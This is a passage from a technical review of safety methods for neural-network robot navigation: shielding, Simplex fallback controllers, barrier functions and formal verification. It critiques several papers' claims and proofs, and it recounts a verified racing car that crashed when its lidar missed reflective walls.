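Their main test is Particle World, a simulation in which a small square robot has to reach a target among walls and obstacles. The policy receives eight numbers: the free distance in four directions, and the coordinates of the robot and the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 units, and its four outputs give a step length for each direction. The robot moves in the direction with the highest output. The safety property forbids any step longer than the free distance in that direction, and it covers the entire input space.

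Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and selected the five best. These five reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 trials, yet the verifier found a counterexample for each. The researchers report that none of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on the whole input space.

A policy that completes 100 runs without a collision could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%. When Corsi and colleagues tested a shield's drawbacks, they also ran the same five policies without it and recorded collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are shares of runs, all five policies would complete 100 runs each without a collision about 16% of the time, so the clean trials were somewhat lucky but not surprising. Some counterexamples may still be harmless, because the property covers every combination of position and distances, including ones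 that no arena produces.

With a shield that checked every action, the collisions disappeared. The shield changed 5% to 11% of the actions. The policies alone collided far less often than that, so many of the changed actions would probably have done no harm. Computing took 31 to 40 times as long as without the shield. To reduce this cost, Corsi and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. **Splitting.** ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the section on maps, divides the input space into boxes labelled safe or unsafe. This took four to eight minutes per policy.
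2. **Verification.** Marabou checks every box labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors.
3. **Clustering.** About 60,000 unsafe boxes remain on average, and searching such a long list at every step would use up much of the time saved. A clustering algorithm therefore merges them into fewer, larger boxes. These may include some safe inputs, on which the shield then runs needlessly, but they leave out no unsafe box.
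4. **Simplification.** A logic solver rewrites the unsafe boxes as a shorter formula. This proved slightly slower to use than the boxes themselves, so the researchers left it out of their measurements.
5. **Shielding.** A program constructs the shield from the safety rules in under three seconds. It treats driving as a game in which the surroundings choose the sensor readings and the shield answers with an action, and it looks for a strategy that keeps the rules whatever the readings are. The robot then runs the shield only when its observation lies in an unsafe box.

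The method was tested on five policies in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, a robot task in which the policy receives the same kind of input as the TurtleBot's.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check of the "safe" boxes | yes | no |
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
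| Share of steps with the guided shield active | 29–45% | 1–62% |

The times are multiples of what the policy takes alone. The network is small and runs very quickly, so a robot that makes five decisions a second might tolerate even a factor of 40. The factors also depend on the 1,000 rules that Corsi and colleagues encoded for each task. Looking up the boxes also takes time. For one navigation policy, the shield was active in only 1.3% of steps, which should have raised the computing time by about 5%, but the measured increase was 60%.

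The "no" in the table matters most for a real robot, because it means that Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check in Mapless Navigation to save time. They relied only on statistical labels to decide where to switch the shield off, and a box labelled safe this way can still contain unsafe inputs. They conclude that safety is guaranteed throughout the input domain, but the navigation results don't support this. A formal check could only have added boxes to the unsafe list, so the shield would have been active at least as often. They also concede that a robot that satisfies their rules could still collide with something in this task, because an obstacle can stand between two laser beams.

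Two details weaken the guarantee even where the check took place. Corsi and colleagues say they typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if its score was the highest by a certain margin. If they did so in Particle World, the shield is off for some inputs where a forbidden action may score highest by less than that margin. Their pseudocode also moves a box to the unsafe list only if Marabou finds a counterexample, so a box still undecided after the three-hour limit would remain "safe". This cannot have happened in Particle World, where the whole check took less than three hours per policy, but on a larger network the method would need to treat undecided boxes as unsafe.

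### Handing over to a simpler controller

The robot can also hand control to a different controller for a while, instead of correcting single actions. The *Simplex architecture* combines a capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a switch between them. Engineers originally proposed it for upgrading the software of control systems while they were running. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe.

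Before each action, the switch computes where the network's chosen action would take the robot. If the robot would stay in the recoverable region, the switch carries out that action. Otherwise it uses the fallback, whose actions keep the robot in the region by definition. The region is therefore invariant whatever the network does. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even when the network is too large to verify.

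Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, applied this to a simulated round rover with 32 distance sensors that looks for a target among fixed obstacles. The fallback takes over if, after the next 0.1 s, the shortest sensor reading would be less than

$$0.2 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.01 \ \text{metres}.$$

The three terms are a safety distance, the braking distance at speed $v$, and an allowance for obstacles that protrude between two beams. They add up to 0.41 m at the top speed of 0.8 m/s. The fallback is to brake, turn to a randomly chosen free direction and drive off.

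In the traditional design, the fallback then stays in control permanently, so the robot may never complete its task. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy once every sensor reads at least 0.81 m. The gap between the two distances prevents constant switching.

Where the policy has not been verified, the robot's safety depends on the fallback controller. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues criticise the common practice of assuming that the fallback is correct and its recoverable region known, because the architecture then loses all the guarantees it is supposed to provide. They instead compute the states that the fallback can reach, and use them to prove that it is correct and to establish the states from which it can recover.

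Such computations overestimate what can happen, so the proved region is usually too small and the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore extend the region while the robot drives. When the network proposes an action that would take the robot outside the region, a program tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from there. If the program succeeds, it adds the new states to the region and the network keeps control.

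In a simulation of a car on a race track, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. Each additional proof took less than a second, and a decision that needed no new proof took about 10 milliseconds. After the first laps, the number of new proofs settled at around 40 per lap. The researchers also varied how much they enlarged the set of states in each proof. At the smallest setting, the program extended the region 2,945 times and the fallback took over 123 times. At the largest, the program extended the region only 803 times, but the fallback took over 268 times because proofs about larger sets failed more often.

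The proofs hold for a car that can change its speed instantly and so has no braking distance. Braking distance was the robot's only difficulty in front of the wall.

### A TurtleBot that computes ahead while driving

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested switching on a simulated TurtleBot that has to turn left between walls. Unlike the policies discussed so far, its network receives the robot's position and heading on a map instead of laser readings, and it learned by imitating 100 obstacle-free demonstration runs, not by reinforcement learning. The researchers then placed obstacles in the robot's path that only the laser could detect.

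Every 0.2 s, a program called POLAR-Express computes a set that contains every position the robot can reach under the network over the next few steps. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a fallback controller takes over and steers the robot counterclockwise around it at a constant distance. Meanwhile, the program keeps computing the set the robot could reach under the network from its current position. When the set no longer overlaps an obstacle, the network takes over again.

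On a laptop, looking 10 steps ahead took less than 0.2 s on average when the polynomials enclosing the robot's path had degree 3 or less. Looking 15 steps ahead took 0.26 s, too long for the cycle. Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious, partly because the overestimates add up. When the robot looked 30 steps ahead instead of 10, the fallback was in control 32% of the time, up from 27%, and the trip took about 89 seconds, up from 78.

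Yang and colleagues' runs, with one obstacle and with several, suggest that run-time reachability is feasible for a slow robot and a small network, but they don't establish a guarantee. The average computation time is below 0.2 s, but single computations could take longer. The method assumes that the fallback is safe, which is the practice Maderbacher and colleagues object to, and the fallback's steering formula accounts for only one obstacle. Unlike Phan and colleagues' rule, the switching rule tests whether the robot would soon hit something under the network's control, but not whether the fallback could still prevent the collision. This difference is small at the TurtleBot's top speed of 0.22 m/s, but a faster robot might detect the danger correctly and still be unable to avoid it.

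### Retraining on the failures

A robot that often falls back on a simpler controller gets little benefit from its policy. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the policy network whenever the simpler controller is running. The network continues to propose actions, a simulation predicts where each would have taken the robot, and any action that would have taken it out of the recoverable region receives a penalty of 20,000.

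The fallback took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, and these takeovers provided about 71,000 rounds of retraining. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, and ended a run when the network proposed an action that would have triggered the fallback.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the switch | 100 | 8 |
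| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to this course. Eight runs in 1,000 still needed the fallback.

The effect of training behind a shield depends on how the training algorithm handles the shield's corrections. In Phan and colleagues' experiment with an inverted pendulum, some policies were trained only on the corrected actions, as if these were the policies' own outputs. Without the shield, these policies made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while policies that had received a penalty for each such move made none. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that penalizing every correction gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

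Failures can also provide starting points for further training. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the observation just before a collision and widens each number in it to a small interval, for example 0.03 to 0.08 for a nearby obstacle. The resulting box has the same form as the input set of a safety property. Some later training runs begin in situations from such boxes, which the policy would otherwise rarely meet, and the share of these runs falls as training continues.

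Any retraining invalidates earlier proofs about the network. A Simplex system can keep its guarantee after retraining because the guarantee depends on the fallback. Verification-guided shielding needs a new map after each retraining, since with the old one the shield might be off where the new policy is unsafe.

### Conditions for a successful correction

The robot has to detect danger early enough to respond. The guided shield looks up the current observation, so it reacts only when the robot is already in an unsafe box. This is enough in Particle World, where the rule concerns a single step and the robot stands still between steps. But a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 26 cm during a 0.26 s computation.

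The robot also has to detect the obstacle. Phan and colleagues assume that nothing protrudes more than 1 cm between two neighbouring beams, which is plausible with 32 beams and obstacles at least 50 cm wide. The TurtleBot's seven beams are 30° apart, which leaves a 21 cm gap between neighbouring beams at a distance of 41 cm. A chair leg fits into this gap without changing any readings, so a shield that relies on them cannot react to it. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system must also be verified, to show that its errors stay within known bounds.

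The robot must always have a safe action available. A shield that only forbids collisions before the next choice would have approved every move of the robot that drove too fast towards the wall, until no safe action was left. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to also has a safe action. The guarantee requires the robot to start in such a state, so it doesn't cover a robot that somebody switches on in any other state or pushes into one.

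The shield's rules and its model of the robot must be correct. The model may be simpler than reality, but it must allow for everything the real robot can do. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer (2018) that checks during operation whether the robot's latest movement agrees with the model. This check can reveal an error only after the robot has moved in a way the model excludes.

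Many fallback controllers end by stopping the robot, which is safe only if it stops in a safe place. The TurtleBot has no stop action and would have to turn on the spot instead. The fallback on the simulated race track steers the car to the middle of the track and leaves it there, which is safe if there are no other cars on the track. Phan and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated insulin pump, where the fallback switches the pump off. Switching it off doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the fallback has to take over well before the patient's blood sugar is too low. For robots among people, engineers often settle for passive safety. Certified products have protective stops with their own requirements, which a later section covers.

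## Can a map of unsafe inputs be turned into a barrier that corrects the policy?

Verification-guided shielding uses a map of unsafe inputs to determine when the shield runs, but engineers still write the rules that the shield enforces. In their 2025 paper on barrier functions, Marzari and colleagues try to derive the rule from the map. They enumerate the inputs on which a policy acts unsafely, remove them, and use the remaining inputs as the safe set of a barrier function, which corrects the policy while the robot drives.

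They tested this in simulation on a TurtleBot 3 in a cluttered room with fixed obstacles and on a drone boat exposed to drift and sensor noise, and then on a real TurtleBot. The policy differs from the one in the earlier sections. It receives 15 laser readings from all around the robot, each averaged over a cone, as well as the robot's position and orientation and the direction and distance of the target. It outputs a forward speed $v$ and a turning speed $\omega$ instead of choosing among three actions.

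### From collisions to boxes

Whenever the robot collides during training, a program records what the robot observed and did. The researchers took this step from an earlier method, CROP, which Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) developed in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* because hand-written lists of safety properties leave gaps. Like the later ε-retrain, CROP widens the observation just before a collision into a small box, within which the policy must not choose the action that caused the collision. It merges two similar boxes into the smallest box that contains both. It keeps two boxes separate if, on some beam, their intervals are more than 0.1 apart and at least one interval lies in a danger range such as 0 to 0.09.

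In an arena that none of the policies had seen in training, policies penalised according to five hand-written properties had an average collision cost of 84.9, compared with 1.8 for CROP. But policies penalised for each collision scored 2.4, so the gap is mostly due to how poor the hand-written list was.

In the barrier paper, the researchers go through the collisions recorded after training and, by hand, define a safety property for a box of inputs around each one. ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the section on maps, then searches each box for the parts where the policy violates its property. If a policy outputs speeds, the property needs to set a speed limit instead of forbidding an action. For a related experiment in the doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (signed in February 2026), Marzari set this limit at the lowest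 speeds that would cause a collision.

The boxes surround only the situations where the robot crashed during training. A policy may also act unsafely in situations it never encountered, and this procedure doesn't check those.

### From boxes to a correction

Let $B_i$ be the box around the $i$-th recorded collision and $U_i$ the part of it that ε-ProVe labels unsafe. Marzari and colleagues define the safe set as

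$$C = \bigcup_i \,(B_i \setminus U_i),$$

the union of what remains of each box, and state as a proposition that $C$ is a valid safe set for a barrier function. The barrier function itself is

$$h = \|p - p_{\text{obs}}\|^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2, \qquad d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(\sigma,\ \|p - p_{\text{area}}\|^2\right).$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the position of an obstacle the sensor has detected, and $p_{\text{area}}$ is the centre of an enumerated unsafe region. The researchers set the threshold $\sigma$ by hand according to the sensor's precision.

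While the robot drives, a small optimisation looks for the corrections $v^{c}$ and $\omega^{c}$ to the policy's two speeds that minimise

$$(v^{c})^2 + (\omega^{c})^2$$

and still satisfy the barrier condition, which limits how fast $h$ may fall. If the policy's own speeds satisfy it, both corrections are zero.

Suppose $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 40 cm, $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and the TurtleBot faces an obstacle 50 cm straight ahead. Then $h = 0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$, and driving at speed $v$ lowers $h$ at the rate $2 \times 0.5 \times v = v$. The condition therefore permits at most 0.09 m/s. If the policy commands 0.2 m/s, the optimisation subtracts 0.11 m/s and leaves the turning speed unchanged. At 45 cm the limit is about 0.05 m/s, and it falls to zero at 40 cm.

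The boat needs one more stage, because its real controls are the thrusts of two propellers. A second controller predicts the boat's motion over a short horizon and chooses thrusts that bring it close to the corrected speeds.

### Results

Marzari and colleagues trained policies from 15 random seeds with three algorithms. PPO received no information about collisions, PPO with a penalty lost 0.01 of reward for them, and PPOLag had a collision budget of zero. All three still produced collisions at the end of training. In tests over 100 simulated trajectories, adding the barrier eliminated collisions and raised the success rate for every algorithm on both machines. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, give the figures for the boat:

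| Algorithm | Success, policy alone | Success with barrier | Collisions, policy alone | Collisions with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0 |
| PPO with penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0 |
| PPOLag | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0 |

The two smallest collision rates are too low to be shares of runs. Even with 100 runs for each of 15 seeds, a single collision would give a rate of 0.067%. The two rates may be fractions mislabeled as percentages, which would make them 0.7% and 0.1%.

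For plain PPO, the barrier cut the collision rate by 11 percentage points but raised the success rate by only 3. Assuming no run counts as both a success and a collision, the share of runs that ended in neither grew from about 5% to 13%, so most of the boats that no longer crashed still didn't arrive. For the two safer algorithms, that share fell from 10% to 3% and from 16% to 6%.

On the real TurtleBot, the researchers used the three best PPOLag policies and averaged the results over ten trajectories. Success rose from 72.7% to 100%, and collisions fell from 24.9% to zero. Neither 72.7% nor 24.9% corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 10 or 30, so the averaging must have been more complicated than the description suggests. The difference is still large, but ten collision-free runs establish little about the true collision rate, as a later section shows.

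### Checking the proof

Marzari and colleagues say their framework guarantees safe navigation, and that guarantee depends on the proposition about $C$. Their proof has essentially one step. Each box is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. They argue that removing finitely many closed sets from a compact set leaves a compact set, and that each remainder is therefore a valid safe set. The objections in the rest of this section to the proposition and the formulas come from an independent check of the preprint's equations, not from Marzari and colleagues.

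The step is false as stated, because removing a closed region from a compact set can leave a set that isn't compact. For example, removing [0, 0.1] from [0, 1] leaves (0.1, 1], which isn't closed. This is easy to fix by enlarging each unsafe region slightly and removing only the interior of the enlarged region. The remaining set is compact and contains no point of the original unsafe regions.

Taking the union of the boxes can put unsafe observations back into the "safe" set. Suppose one box forbids driving fast and an overlapping box forbids turning left. If the policy drives too fast on an observation in both boxes, that observation is removed from the first box. But it stays in the second as long as the policy doesn't turn left, so the union still includes it. To avoid this, one would have to take the union of all boxes first and then remove all unsafe regions from it.

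Even after this change, $C$ contains only observations close to a recorded crash. A robot in the middle of an empty hall is outside $C$, so a controller that kept the robot inside $C$ would always keep it near obstacles. Elsewhere the paper describes the safe set as the policy's whole input space minus the unsafe regions, which is a different set and probably the intended one. That set would still include the boxes that ε-ProVe leaves undecided, so it is less cautious than Marzari and colleagues imply by calling their use of the map conservative.

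A barrier function needs, at every point of the set, an available action that keeps the robot inside, and none of these repairs provides that. For example, the set for the robot with weak brakes could contain all distances to the wall from 0 to 10 m and all speeds towards it from 0 to 1 m/s. This set is compact, but at a distance of 1 cm and a speed of 1 m/s, no braking can keep the robot in it. Marzari and colleagues also point out that a smooth function exists that is non-negative everywhere on $C$, but this is trivial because the constant function 1 has that property.

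A more basic difficulty would remain even with better mathematics. An enumerated region is one where the *policy* would choose badly. Once a barrier corrects the policy, such a region is harmless if a good action exists there, because the robot will take that action instead. Conversely, a policy may choose the best available action in a situation where every action leads to a crash. The safe set of a barrier function depends on the robot's motion and its surroundings, and the policy's mistakes reveal little about either.

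### Readings, positions and the formula for h

The formula for $h$ needs $p_{\text{area}}$ to be a place in the room, but ε-ProVe returns boxes of inputs. Since the inputs include the robot's position, one could get the place from the box. The region would then be tied to the training room's coordinates, say 2 m east and 3 m north of the origin, where the robot crashed. These coordinates mean nothing in another building, although Marzari and colleagues say the approach is independent of the training environment. Alternatively, one could use the laser readings to calculate an obstacle's position relative to the robot. This works anywhere, but the barrier already has that information in $p_{\text{obs}}$.

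Another problem is that the formula makes the safe distance grow as the robot moves *away* from an unsafe region. With $\sigma = 0.4$, a robot within 63 cm of the centre has to keep 40 cm from obstacles, while a robot 2 m from the centre has to keep 4 m. The formula also squares a distance that is already squared, so it subtracts a fourth power of metres from a second power. A robot that followed the formula would count as unsafe almost everywhere in an ordinary room, so the software on the robot probably computes something else.

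To find out how $h$ changes as the robot moves, Marzari and colleagues differentiate the first term only, as if $d_{\text{safe}}$ were constant. This is correct where $\sigma$ is the larger of the two values. Elsewhere the gradient with respect to position should be

$$\nabla h = 2(p - p_{\text{obs}}) - 4\,\|p - p_{\text{area}}\|^2\,(p - p_{\text{area}}).$$

The missing term can reverse the sign of the derivative. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from an obstacle, and the centre of an unsafe region lies between them, 30 cm from the obstacle. Then $h$ is 0.18. The printed derivative is positive when the robot moves away from the obstacle, which implies that $h$ rises. But after the robot moves 10 cm further away, $h$ is −0.30, so the robot has left the safe set while satisfying the constraint.

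The printed constraint also handles turning incorrectly. In the stated TurtleBot model, forward speed changes the robot's position and turning speed changes only its heading. Since $h$ depends only on position, turning has no immediate effect on it, but the printed constraint includes a term for turning speed, as though turning moved the robot sideways. Suppose an obstacle is 30 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left, exactly at the safe distance, and the policy outputs 0.2 m/s straight ahead. The true condition requires the robot to stop. The printed constraint is satisfied if the robot slows to 0.1 m/s and turns right at 6° per second, so the optimisation selects that action and the robot keeps approaching the obstacle at 7 cm/s.

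The extra term would be right for a point fixed 1 m in front of the wheels, because such a point swings sideways when the robot turns. One possible repair is to apply $h$ to a point a short distance $\ell$ ahead of the wheels, multiply the turning term by $\ell$, and add $\ell$ to the safe distance to protect the centre of the robot as well.

### What prevented the collisions?

If $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the constant $\sigma$, most of these problems disappear, and a short argument gives the TurtleBot a valid guarantee without using the network or the map. Standing still keeps $h$ constant, which satisfies the barrier condition for every stationary obstacle at once. An allowed action therefore always exists, and a robot that can stop immediately never comes closer than $\sigma$ to an obstacle it detects.

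Even this simple version fails for the boat. If a current carries the boat sideways towards a rock exactly to its right, no command satisfies the condition at the safe distance, because forward speed moves the boat at right angles to the rock's direction and turning doesn't move it at all. The optimisation also sets no upper limit on the speeds it can request, although the thrusts are limited.

Keeping a fixed distance from obstacles may thus explain the absence of collisions without the enumerated unsafe regions. Because $d_{\text{safe}}$ is never smaller than $\sigma$, the full barrier is at least as strict as the plain one, but the regions cannot reduce collisions further if the plain barrier already prevents them all. The unsafe regions may also be very small. In Marzari's thesis, trained PPOLag policies for a related navigation task violated the safety property in 0.013%, 0.05% and 0.1%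 of three boxes collected around unsafe situations, and none of the eight algorithms exceeded 1% in any box. If the regions in the barrier experiments were similar, removing them left the boxes almost unchanged.

The rise in the success rate is some evidence to the contrary. Marzari and colleagues report that policies sometimes get stuck in open space and that the barrier helps them recover. The optimisation as printed can't do this for a stationary robot inside the safe set, because standing still is allowed there and the correction is zero. It makes a stationary robot move only where $h$ is negative. Either the enumerated regions made $h$ negative where policies get stuck, or the software contains something missing from the equations.

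An ablation, which repeats an experiment with one component removed, could settle much of this. The same policies would drive from the same starting points under four conditions:

- without a barrier
- with $d_{\text{safe}}$ fixed at $\sigma$
- with the full barrier
- with the full barrier, but with the unsafe regions moved to random places.

If the second and third conditions gave the same results, the enumeration would have contributed nothing. If the third did better than the fourth, the location of the regions would matter. Recording how often the second term in $d_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds $\sigma$ would also help, as would repeating the test in a room not used in training. The preprint does not describe such a comparison, and it links to a video of the robot but not to code.

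The barrier paper also appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. A 2026 survey by Marzari and two colleagues lists the system among methods with a probabilistic guarantee over many steps, and refers to high confidence over long horizons. Two of the survey's three authors are also among the barrier paper's four. But ε-ProVe's confidence applies to the volume of boxes, and the preprint does not convert it into a probability that the robot completes a journey safely.

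### Proving that a safe action always exists

The missing condition can be written so that a computer can check it. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, state it with the machine's limits included: in every state, the best action *within those limits* must satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose the state changes at the rate $m_0(s) + \sum_j a_j m_j(s)$, where $m_0$ is the motion without any command and each command $a_j$ lies between $-A_j$ and $A_j$. The best value for each command is then always one of its two limits, and the condition becomes

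$$\nabla h \cdot m_0 + \sum_j A_j\,|\nabla h \cdot m_j| \ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

This agrees with the earlier result for the robot and the wall. With $h = d - v^2/2b$, the left-hand side is 0 and the inequality holds. With $h = d$, it is $-v$, and the inequality fails close to the wall.

Trotti, a co-author of the 2025 system, has since worked on robots with inertia. Trotti and Meli (2026), in *Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Predictive Control*, observe that a barrier based only on position gives such a robot no immediate control, because its motors change its speed first and its position only later. They therefore add a term for the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the obstacle:

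$$h = \gamma_d\,(d - R) + \gamma_a\,(\cos\beta - \Phi).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, $R$ the sum of their radii, $\Phi$ the cosine of the angle, and $\beta$ the angle below which the robot is on a collision course. In the paper's simulations and hardware tests, this barrier, which contains no enumerated regions, slowed the robot in time where simpler barriers failed.

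Their safety theorem assumes that the optimisation always has a solution and never needs its "slack", an allowance for breaking the constraint when the motors are too weak to satisfy it. The inequality above shows why the allowance matters. When the robot heads straight for a stationary obstacle, $\Phi$ is 1, its highest value. Braking doesn't change the direction of travel, and a slight turn leaves the cosine almost unchanged, so no command affects how fast $h$ falls at that instant. In a head-on approach, $h$ depends on distance alone, as $h = d$ did at the wall, and the condition fails at the boundary.

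If $h$ is itself a neural network, a verifier must bound both the network and its derivatives over the whole safe set. Hu and colleagues (2025), cited in Marzari and colleagues' survey, propagate symbolic bounds on the derivatives. The certificates in the 2025 verification competition covered at most six state variables. A barrier that used the 15 laser readings directly would have more inputs than that, and it would also need a model of how each reading changes as the robot moves.

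Other methods accept a small probability of failure. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to be positive on states that a safety sensor marked as safe and negative on those it marked as unsafe, and bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe set. The bound applies to the physical robot only if the robot starts inside the learned set and the learned set lies entirely within the true safe set. Evaluating the network once, at the starting state, checks the first condition. A good fit to the training data doesn't establish the second, because that condition concerns every state, including those absent from the data.

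*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* learns a barrier while the robot explores, without being given a model of the robot's motion. The barrier $B$ uses the opposite sign convention, so it is low where the robot starts, high in unsafe states, and falls on average with every step. If $B$ is never negative, starts at no more than 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. This bound requires $B$ to fall on average in the real system. The method estimates the average change from the data it has collected, and its guarantees improve as the robot explores more.

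## Where can a correct proof fail to describe the robot?

A small racing car hit walls in a real hallway despite a proof that it would never come within 30 cm of them. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), who report this in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, found no mistake in the proof. The proof assumes that the car's laser detects every wall, but the real car's laser sometimes missed one.

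### A verified car in a real hallway

In this study, a neural network steered an F1/10 model racing car by turning its laser readings into a steering angle every 0.1 s. The throttle stayed constant, and the car reached about 2.4 m/s. The researchers trained twelve networks that each receive 21 laser beams, six with the algorithm DDPG and six with TD3. They used the verifier Verisig to analyze the closed loop over seven seconds, long enough for one right-angle turn. It checked whether the car would stay at least 30 cm from the walls from every starting position in a range 20 cm wide.

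Such a proof needs a model of the car's motion and a model of the laser that calculates each reading from the car's position and the surrounding walls. Most of the computing time went to these models, and only about 10% to the network itself. Beams almost parallel to a wall are particularly difficult because a small turn can change their length considerably. If the wall is 75 cm to the side, turning the car by one degree can lengthen such a beam from 4.3 to 4.8 m. Verisig therefore had to split the range of starting positions into pieces 2 to 5 mm wide, which took on average between 1 and 6.5 hours each. It completed the proof for ten of the twelve networks. For the other two, it had not finished after ten hours, even with 1 mm pieces.

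The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions. They tested each network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times without covers.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trained with TD3, all verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
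| 2 trained with DDPG, no result | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered hallway, the two networks without a proof did at least as well as the ten with one. These runs therefore mainly confirm that the laser model is accurate when nothing reflects the beams, a narrower claim than the strong correlation between verification and safe driving that Ivanov and colleagues report there. A separate measurement also supports the model's accuracy, since more than 90% of the unreflected readings taken with the car standing still were within 5 cm of its prediction.

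In the uncovered hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs. Results there depended on the training algorithm and hardly at all on whether a network had a proof. The researchers later reproduced similar behaviour in simulation by deleting five beams at random around the turn, a pattern much like that in a laser scan from one of the real crashes. Of the four networks they show, the two trained with DDPG then stayed safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and the two trained with TD3 in 75% and 83%. The researchers tried but failed to train a network that could handle such faults.

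### When a missing echo looks like free space

When a surface reflects the beam away from the sensor, the racing car receives the maximum range of 5 m, as if the hallway were open in that direction. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same car, gives metallic surfaces as an example and describes the result as apparent gaps in the surroundings. Glass causes similar errors because it lets most of the light through, and a matt black surface may send back too little of it.

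A laser that scans a single horizontal plane also misses anything above or below that plane. The TurtleBot is only 19 cm tall, but its lidar is on top, so it may not detect a shoe or the flat foot of an office chair. A taller robot with its laser near the floor can detect the legs of a table and still drive its upper half into the table top.

Suppose the TurtleBot stands 16 cm in front of a glass door and its front beam reads 1. The forward-collision property covers only front readings from 0.135 to 0.185, so the policy can drive forward without violating it. Extending the property to every possible observation wouldn't help, because the same nine numbers could describe an open room, where "forward" is the right action.

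One could require the policy to stay safe even if any one beam wrongly reads 1. This is too strict for seven beams 30° apart, because an obstacle that only the front beam can detect would produce the same observation as free space when that beam fails. A policy without memory could then meet the requirement only by never driving forward in free space. The requirement becomes reasonable with many narrowly spaced beams, because neighbouring beams detect a wall that one beam misses. But verifying it then takes a lot of computation, since there are 20,349 ways to lose five of the racing car's 21 beams, and the lost beams can change at every step.

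Memory is another partial remedy. Ivanov and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which could detect when a wall suddenly disappears from the sensor readings. This works for a surface that the sensor misses now and then, but not for a glass door that it has never detected.

To detect an obstacle that leaves no trace in its laser data, the robot needs a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as ultrasound, or a bumper that stops it on contact. In *Perception simplex*, for example, a classical algorithm checks a neural network's obstacle detection. The researchers could establish strict bounds on what this algorithm detects, so it can catch obstacles that the network overlooks in the laser data. But neither this algorithm nor a shield that uses the same laser can find an obstacle that is missing from the data.

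### Small errors in every reading

Besides the large errors that lost echoes cause in a few readings, lasers make small errors in every reading, which are easier to include in a proof. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called VIA that includes these small errors in a proof after training. The training limits the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes, which is stricter than limiting the average over all episodes.

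The policy drives a simulated TurtleBot among eight cylinders by choosing a forward speed and a turning speed. For each observation along a recorded journey, a program called POLAR computes intervals guaranteed to contain the two speeds the policy would choose, even if each input is off by as much as 0.01. The researchers then take the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, which gives nine combinations, and simulate where each would take the robot before its next decision. They count the state as safe if the robot stays more than 40 cm from every obstacle in all nine cases.

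They compared VIA with six other training methods. TD3 has no safety constraint, and RCPO penalises the expected cost.

| Method | Runs ending in a collision | States counted as safe, all runs | States counted as safe, colliding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| TD7 | 12.0% | 95.1% | 84.7% |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | 98.4% | 85.2% |
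| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 94.3% | 86.4% |

TD3 ranks second by share of safe states but fifth by collisions, with almost four times as many collisions as RCPO. Both rankings can be right because the share is calculated over individual states, while collisions are counted per run. He and colleagues report computing times that imply about 90 evaluated states per run. A robot that crashed in every run could therefore score almost 99% on safe states if only the last state before each crash failed the test.

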